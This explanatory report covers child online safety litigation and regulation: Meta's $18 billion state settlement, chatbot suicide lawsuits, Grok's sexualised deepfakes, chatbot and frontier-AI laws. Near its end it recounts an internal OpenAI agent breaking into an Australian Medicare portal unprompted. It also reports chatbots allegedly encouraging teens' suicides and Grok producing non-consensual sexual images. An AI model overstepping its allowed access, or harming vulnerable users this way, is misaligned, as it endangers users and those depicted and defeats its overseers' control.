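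A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta broke the state's consumer-protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. State investigators had set up accounts posing as children, and adults had sent those accounts sexual messages. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, and the jury set the total at $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. The court later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to children's mental health, bringing the judgment to nearly $1 billion by August, according to EPIC.

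New Mexico has since won far more in a separate privacy case over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of Facebook users' data. The judgment was $25 billion, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). That exceeds the maximum that all the states in the child-safety settlement can receive together, although the claims are different and an appeal could reduce the judgment.

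### What Meta agreed to

The states' own trial began in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. PBS reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started to testify, and Zuckerberg was among the expected witnesses. The parties settled on August 26 after more than two years of negotiations, so the trial seems to have hastened a deal already in progress. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

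News reports give different totals because Meta reached two agreements. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the main one covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Together, the agreements cover every state except Florida and New Mexico and total about $18 billion.

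Gonzalez Rogers approved the main agreement the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). The legal test was whether the deal was fair, reasonable and consistent with the law and public policy. The parties had filed their joint motion hours earlier, as PPC Land reports, so outsiders had almost no chance to object.

Most of the terms last for ten years. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describe the main ones for users under 18:

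- **Time.** Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, including any second accounts that Meta detects. Only a parent can lift the limit.
- **Night.** The apps block teenagers from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees otherwise.
- **Notifications.** Meta mutes most of them during school hours and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- **Feeds.** Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised and can turn off autoplay. Parents can require both.
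- **Appearance and comparison.** Meta hides "like" counts and blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- **Reports.** Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the overnight block, so teenagers can still message friends at 2 a.m. The exemption makes the restrictions less isolating but also less likely to improve their sleep.

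The most important change is probably the use of defaults. Almost no teenagers use a safety tool that they have to switch on themselves, as Meta had predicted of its optional break reminder. A limit that only a parent can switch off should affect many more of them, though how many depends on how often parents agree to switch it off, which nobody yet knows. Meta also agreed to time limits and overnight blocks even though Gonzalez Rogers had said that Section 230 prevented plaintiffs from demanding these features by calling their absence a defect.

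None of this works for a teenager whom Meta takes for an adult, so the agreement requires age assurance to find users under 18 who gave an adult's birthday, and to remove children under 13. Meta already used software for this in Australia, but many children there kept their accounts. The American agreement adds an independent auditor, who will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. According to Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press story, the auditor will assess both whether Meta has introduced the features and how well they work. European auditors under the DSA have mostly checked compliance, so the American audits could produce more useful evidence if the states publish it.

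### How much $18 billion is to Meta

Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years. If it pays the full $18 billion, the instalments will average $1.8 billion a year, about 0.9% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The full amount equals about 33 days of that revenue. Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day of the announcement.

About 30% of the settlement money depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. Meta puts the guaranteed part at $12.7 billion and the conditional part at $5.3 billion, and these figures seem to include Texas. *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion. By Meta's figure, the guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue.

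Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the deal. That is less than the guaranteed payments, presumably because money due in 2035 is worth less than money due today. The figure suggests that Meta did not expect to pay the conditional part.

Total revenue may be the wrong comparison, though, since most of it comes from adults and much of it from outside the US. Raffoul and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Instagram had earned about $4 billion in a year from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. Meta's payments of $1.8 billion a year are almost half of that. But Meta owes the money regardless of how many teenagers use Instagram or for how long, so the payments give it no reason to change the product. Any change has to come from the court-enforced restrictions reducing the time teenagers spend looking at advertisements.

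### YouTube and TikTok

Meta says it will release the conditional money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, an overnight block and age assurance, and make matching payments. Meta's announcement indicates that each rival would have to match the $5.3 billion, while the Associated Press describes the sum as split between them. If the rivals agree to similar terms, Meta will also extend its overnight block to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and cut its daily limit to one hour. The newsletter Platformer describes this limit as one hour per app, which would allow a teenager who uses two of Meta's apps to spend two hours a day on them.

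A sensible reason for such a condition is that a company that restricts itself alone may lose users without making them any safer. Britain's pornography laws sent many visitors to sites without age checks, and a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. But Meta also gains if its rivals have to accept the same restrictions, and the states now have a financial interest in imposing them. Keller, who has found no precedent for the arrangement, calls it a "bounty". An attorney general who sues TikTok might seek the terms that would release Meta's money, when the aim should be to protect children.

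So far the condition hasn't worked as Meta said it hoped. In September, YouTube declined to join the settlement. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told CNN that the company had already invested heavily in protecting young users (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*).

TikTok settled that month, but only with Alabama. It will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. The full $300 million is close to the average of $333 million that each attorney general could eventually get from Meta. But Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's, although the two agreements share some wording. If other states accept Alabama's terms, they will have collected similar sums from both companies but left teenagers with an easy alternative to Instagram.

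### Florida's objection and the states' case for the deal

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to sign and called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm Meta had done. Florida is still suing. New Mexico's results give him some support. The state has only about 2 million people, but its child-safety judgment of nearly $1 billion is about three times the most the average participant can get from the settlement.

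The other attorneys general can respond that New Mexico's money is still at risk on appeal, while theirs is mostly guaranteed. Rob Bonta of California stressed that the changes would come within months. If the states had continued, the Oakland trial would have run into October, appeals and trials for the other states would have followed, and children would have kept using the old product in the meantime. A jury could also have decided that the states had not proved their case. Even if the states had won, some of the most useful terms might not have survived an appeal, given what the judge had ruled about Section 230.

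Supporters also see the deal as proof that lawsuits can force a company to act. James Steyer, of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said in a statement quoted by Bansal and Hendrix that the prospect of "paying real money works". He also credited damaging trial evidence and pending legislation in California. Specialists interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thought many of the terms may limit use and unhealthy comparisons, but that regulation may still be necessary.

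Other critics think the states got too much. The think tank AEI lists the complaints that age assurance threatens privacy and anonymity, that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them, and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". Keller expands on the constitutional point. NetChoice or a user can challenge a state law in court, but a settlement has no obvious challenger, because Meta has agreed to it and teenagers were never a party.

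Courts spent years deciding whether Florida and Georgia could restrict teenagers' accounts, while a settlement imposed limits in 47 states within a day. This is a serious problem. The strongest counterargument is that Meta could always have introduced these limits by choice, and that parents can lift the main ones. But Meta did not choose them freely, because it was facing a trial. *Meta settles landmark lawsuit for $18B* (Hutchinson, 2026) puts the possible cost of that trial at over $1 trillion if users' damage claims are included. That figure looks inflated next to a verdict of $6 million, and the settlement doesn't end users' claims, since individuals and school districts can still sue.

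### FOSTA and the sites that closed

Congress had tried using liability against websites eight years earlier, with much worse results. FOSTA, a law President Trump signed in April 2018, removed Section 230's protection against certain sex-trafficking claims. It also made running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Supporters mainly had in mind Backpage, a classified-advertising site that had used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits by trafficking victims.

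Websites reacted before FOSTA took effect. Two days after the Senate passed the bill, Craigslist closed its American personals section, which included ordinary dating advertisements, saying it could not risk its other services. Reddit banned several forums about paid sex, and some small dating and escort sites shut down. The FBI seized Backpage five days before Trump signed FOSTA, and prosecutors relied on older statutes, so the law did not cause that site's closure.

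Prosecutors then rarely charged anyone with the new crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one case under it in three years. Nobody had won damages under the accompanying provision. Prosecutors told the auditors that they already had success with racketeering and money-laundering charges. Courts have since read the law narrowly. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that victims could use FOSTA's exception to Section 230 against Reddit only if the company itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking, and that ignoring abusive posts was not enough.

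The evidence on harm is suggestive but weak. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, 72% of 98 online respondents said they had become less financially secure after FOSTA and Backpage's closure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group recruited respondents through its own networks, and the survey results don't separate the effect of the law from that of the closure. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp studied the earlier spread of Craigslist's erotic-services section from city to city and estimated that it had cut murders of women by 10% to 17%, perhaps because sex workers could screen clients and work indoors. That effect is surprisingly large, since sex workers make up a small share of murdered women. There is no comparable evidence that FOSTA reduced trafficking. The auditors found that trafficking became harder to investigate because advertisers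 scattered across many sites and some operators moved abroad.

Craigslist could remove nearly all of its legal risk by closing one section, and nobody could sue it over the lawful advertisements lost. A company facing a design claim has the better option of changing the feature and keeping the posts, but only if it can tell which feature is at fault. Gonzalez Rogers's list and the settlement's detailed terms help companies identify such features. The Los Angeles verdict awarded money but ordered no changes, so a small service looking to it for guidance might decide that the safest choice is to keep teenagers out.

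## Chatbots and image generators

Social media companies can answer a design claim by arguing that the harm came from other people's posts. This is harder for an AI company to argue, because its own software generated the text or image.

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children were more likely than adults to use chatbots. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of children had used one in the past six months, compared with 64% of adults, and that 35% of the child users did so daily. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The two summaries disagree on whether the 81% covers that whole age range or only ages 11 to 17. Among child users, 53% mentioned schoolwork and 9% mentioned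 company or someone to talk to. The 9% may miss some personal use, since a child who asks for advice about a friend may not think of it as company.

### Section 230 and text written by a model

Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, and the statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. When a model writes a new paragraph, the company that trained and runs the model seems at least partly responsible for the text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in February 2023, and Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have said it doesn't cover such output.

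AI companies can argue that the user's prompt shapes the answer and that the model learned from other people's writing. This argument is most convincing when a chatbot quotes or summarises a web page, as a search engine does, and much weaker when it plays a character or advises a teenager about his life. Courts often ask whether the company contributed to what makes the material unlawful. A user who dictates a libel and asks for it in verse has supplied the unlawful part himself. When a boy asks for comfort and the chatbot encourages him to die, the encouragement was not in his prompt.

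Courts have said little about whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, partly because companies have won or settled on other grounds. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230. No appeals court appears to have decided the question.

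### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, and had become attached to a bot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the bot had held sexual conversations with him, asked whether he had a plan to kill himself, and urged him to "come home" moments before his death.

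Garcia argued that Character.AI was a defective product and that the company had been negligent and deceptive and had failed to warn of the product's dangers. She also sued the founders and Google. The founders had earlier worked on similar technology at Google and had since returned there.

Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and did not invoke Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the bot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. As with endless feeds, this line is hard to draw, because a design choice such as having a bot profess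 love reaches users only as words.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the bot had caused Sewell's death, and Conway's ruling remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts can follow or ignore.

### Raine v. OpenAI

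Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued.

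The Raines' claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They blame features such as a memory of past chats and a persistently agreeable tone, and say that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to launch before Google. In October 2025 they also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm conversations before Adam died. If they show that it did so knowingly, a jury could award punitive damages.

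OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also listed Section 230 among its defences. The two sides' numbers could both be right. If so, ChatGPT repeatedly recommended a helpline and then continued the conversation, which is a poor safeguard for someone at risk. Causation will still be difficult to prove, as it was for K.G.M. in Los Angeles.

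*Raine* appears to be pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. In October 2026, the litigation group Tech Justice Law announced more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death.

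Cases are harder when the victims never used the chatbot. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The states copy the case against Meta

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Iowa added a separate claim about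 OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

The states are using a strategy much like the one that produced the Meta settlement, and deception claims give them the same legal advantages. But their evidence is less developed, because these complaints rely heavily on whistleblowers and OpenAI's public admissions, whereas the states suing Meta spent years collecting internal research.

### What the companies changed, and when

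| Date | Suits and official action | Company change |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces a suicide-helpline pop-up and other protections the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long chats and promises parental controls |
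| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven companies about companion chatbots | |
| September 16, 2025 | Garcia and Adam's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction |
| September 29, 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 13, 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | |
| October 28–29, 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | The next day, Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 |
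| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI starts introducing age prediction |

The dates strongly suggest that legal pressure affected the timing of OpenAI's parental controls. The company had probably planned some of them before the Raines sued, since it could not have designed them that day. But it said that recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to explain its plans earlier than it intended. The controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, set quiet hours and switch off features such as memory. The parent can't read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of acute distress.

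OpenAI might have built age prediction even without a lawsuit, because it also had a commercial purpose. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as stated age, hours of use and account age, and applies stricter settings if it is unsure. Adults it misjudges can verify their age by sending a selfie or identity document to an outside vendor. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that age checks would let the company treat adults "like adults" and allow erotica for those who proved their age. OpenAI later postponed that plan.

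Character.AI explained its decision more directly, citing news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It did not mention the lawsuits. The company said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it lost much less by excluding them than a company like Snap would.

Meta gave a third kind of reason, its product schedule, for stopping teenagers from using its AI characters in January 2026. It said the pause would last until it had finished a new version with parental controls. The schedule may not be the whole explanation, because New Mexico's child-safety trial was about to begin.

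### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the site with Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly beneath the original. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes victims including politicians and, reportedly, minors. Vergnolle adds that some of the images showed children in sexual positions or suffering physical harm.

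The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had once sued, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the second figure is based on roughly 100 pictures, though accounts of the scandal often present it as a count. It also covers images that looked sexual to the researchers, not all of which would necessarily be illegal. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the scale was enormous.

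X first held users responsible, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 9 it limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but also let them buy access. Five days later it said it had blocked everyone from using Grok on X to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block the generation of such images where they were illegal.

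These restrictions left large gaps. Reuters reporters then gave Grok photos of themselves and colleagues, often saying that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts and 29 of 43 later ones. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so the problem was avoidable. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok's platform.

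Ofcom's chair was more positive speaking to MPs on October 20 and named X as a company that had changed, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Neither the Reuters test nor the June report can show how well Grok's current restrictions work.

No regulator in the main investigations appears to have punished X over the images:

- **UK.** Ofcom has yet to decide its case, which also covers how X handles complaints, according to The News International.
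- **EU.** The Commission opened a case under the DSA in January. It was still open on December 3.
- **Ireland.** The data-protection regulator began a separate privacy inquiry in February.
- **France.** Prosecutors searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider criminal investigation. *Le Monde* later reported that they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Musk has called the investigation a political attack.
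- **California.** The attorney general opened an investigation in January and ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images.

The EU case should be one of the easier ones to decide. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports assessed Grok, although it was part of the site. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the DSA covers it either way. Grok posted its pictures in X's own threads, so it would be hard to accept an argument from X that xAI runs it separately.

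New laws on such images have arrived faster than the rulings. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required American platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the existing one. The new ban can reach small undressing apps far below the DSA's threshold for the largest services, but it won't speed up a slow investigation of X.

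### New duties for chatbots

California's SB 243 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, and excludes bots used only for tasks such as customer service. Operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to a crisis line. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the bot from producing sexual images. From July 2027, operators must file yearly reports on their crisis referrals.

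Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law's duties to minors apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, and it doesn't require an age check, so an operator can avoid those duties by not learning its users' ages. A company that predicts ages, as OpenAI does, may take on more obligations than one that doesn't. California's AB 1043 should narrow this loophole from January 2027, because an app that receives an age signal from a phone will count as knowing the user's age range. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243, saying it could have led to a total ban on minors using chatbots.

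Australia's industry codes, which eSafety registered in September 2025 and which took effect in March 2026, require companies to keep children from using AI companions for sexual conversations or material that encourages self-harm. Unlike SB 243, they also require age checks where that risk is high. A breach can cost up to A$49.5 million. eSafety had already sent legal notices to four companion providers, including Character Technologies, asking how they protected children. The new Digital Duty of Care Act will add a broader duty.

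The UK Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it searches the web, lets users share what it produces or can generate pornography. A bot that only talks privately to one person can fall outside the Act, although a lonely child may be most at risk from that kind. In February 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to apply the illegal-content duties to all chatbots. Those duties would still leave out many harms, such as a child becoming dependent on a bot, which can happen without any illegal content. Ofcom is researching chatbots under its existing duties, according to its *Transparency notice* (2026).

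The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that it had designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that come with designation, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing.

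Most people use ChatGPT to chat, though, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Their reading makes sense, since chat and search share one text box and one model. If OpenAI rejects it, the first risk assessment could cover how ChatGPT cites news sites but leave out conversations like Adam Raine's. The designation will also let outside researchers apply for OpenAI's internal data, which they would need in order to study such conversations.

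### Do the safeguards work?

Independent tests have had mixed results, and most used models that the companies have since replaced. RAND researchers put each of 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, and published the results on the day the Raines sued. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous. All three chatbots were less consistent on questions of intermediate risk, where they have to distinguish curiosity from danger.

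Single questions are also the easiest test. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab reported on longer conversations in which testers posed as teenagers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often missed warning signs spread over several messages, and all did worse as the chats went on, which matches OpenAI's own admission. Children of the Digital Age describes a related concern from an Ofcom discussion paper, that the harm may lie in how a relationship with a bot develops rather than in any one reply. A filter that checks each message separately would miss that kind of harm.

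Parental controls, like other optional tools, can be easy to get around. A *Washington Post* columnist bypassed ChatGPT's in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Age prediction should catch some of the teenagers who do this, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would give them the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since then. A regulator could require yearly error figures, as New York will for social media, but for chatbots the most urgent figure is how many minors a company mistakes for adults.

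## Safety rules for developers of the most capable AI models

Laws on chatbots mostly concern harm to the person using the product. Governments also worry about rarer and much larger harms, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or breaks into computers its developer never told it to access. The rules for these risks apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These rules began as voluntary promises, and most of the American laws that followed require companies to put their promises in writing and keep them.

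### Pledges in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish what each model could and could not do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

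*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise, but it doesn't prove that the company's security is bad, because companies have good reasons to keep security details secret.

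At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

Most of the leading companies did publish safety documents, though often late. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025. One was a draft from xAI, which missed its own deadline for a final version by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety report weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, and Google denied it.

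Companies were less reliable about promises that required computing power or slowed them down. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control future superhuman AI. It dissolved the team within a year, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said they had struggled to get enough computing power. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it made that promise conditional, arguing that a developer who stops alone may leave the lead to less careful rivals.

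That is a serious argument, and advertisers' behaviour on social media suggests that companies do respond to what their competitors get away with. But if a company can relax its promise when its rivals are careless, the promise gives the least protection when competition is most dangerous.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California's legislature tried to replace these promises with a binding duty in August 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, report incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and let the state's attorney general sue developers who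 did so.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models only by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, as had several prominent California Democrats.

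The objection about size can't be the whole explanation, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties only on companies with large revenues. SB 53 leaves out the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, and that omission probably mattered more than size.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

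### Four laws compared

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for another approach, and they recommended "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois then adopted similar laws.

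The EU's AI Act is stricter. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the most demanding ones apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers |
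| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What they must publish | Summary of training data | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework | Safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Reports required, as in the other two states |
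| Outside audit | No yearly audit; the code usually expects outside evaluators | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Within the same $1–3 million range |
| Duties that require a document | Technical records, risk assessments, incident reports | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Framework, incident reports | Framework, incident reports, audit |
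| Duties that require a safer result | Reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Only what the company's own framework promises | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |

The EU put the details in a voluntary code of practice, but developers that don't sign it still have to obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under the code, developers give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a safety report on each model, but much of this stays confidential.

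The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. The amendments left the duties for general-purpose models largely unchanged and gave the AI Office more responsibility for products that developers build on their own models. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards and, if necessary, order a model off the market. It doesn't appear to have fined anyone yet.

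Even the EU's duty to reduce risk depends partly on the company, because the code lets developers propose the level of risk they consider acceptable. This dependence is more obvious in the American states. SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable for the first time, because a company that breaks its published framework can be penalised. But the penalty has little effect on a company whose framework promises little. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have weakened their pledges in much the same way under SB 53.

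Illinois requires yearly audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the first such requirement in any state. The audits should help catch companies that break their promises. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own framework will still miss a framework that is too weak, as happened with some platforms' risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. *A view from DC*, an analysis from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, puts the caps in the three state laws at between $1 million and $3 million. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a $300 million fine in the EU, while California's maximum for one violation is less than that developer's revenue for an hour. Bad publicity and a lawsuit from the attorney general may worry the company more than the fine.

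### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows why the wording of a reporting duty matters. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal, and retrieved public and non-public data.

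The damage was small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said no personal information had been accessed. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles comparing the data to something behind a low fence. He was more concerned that the agent had climbed the fence without being asked. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

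Most of the controversy was about the delay:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

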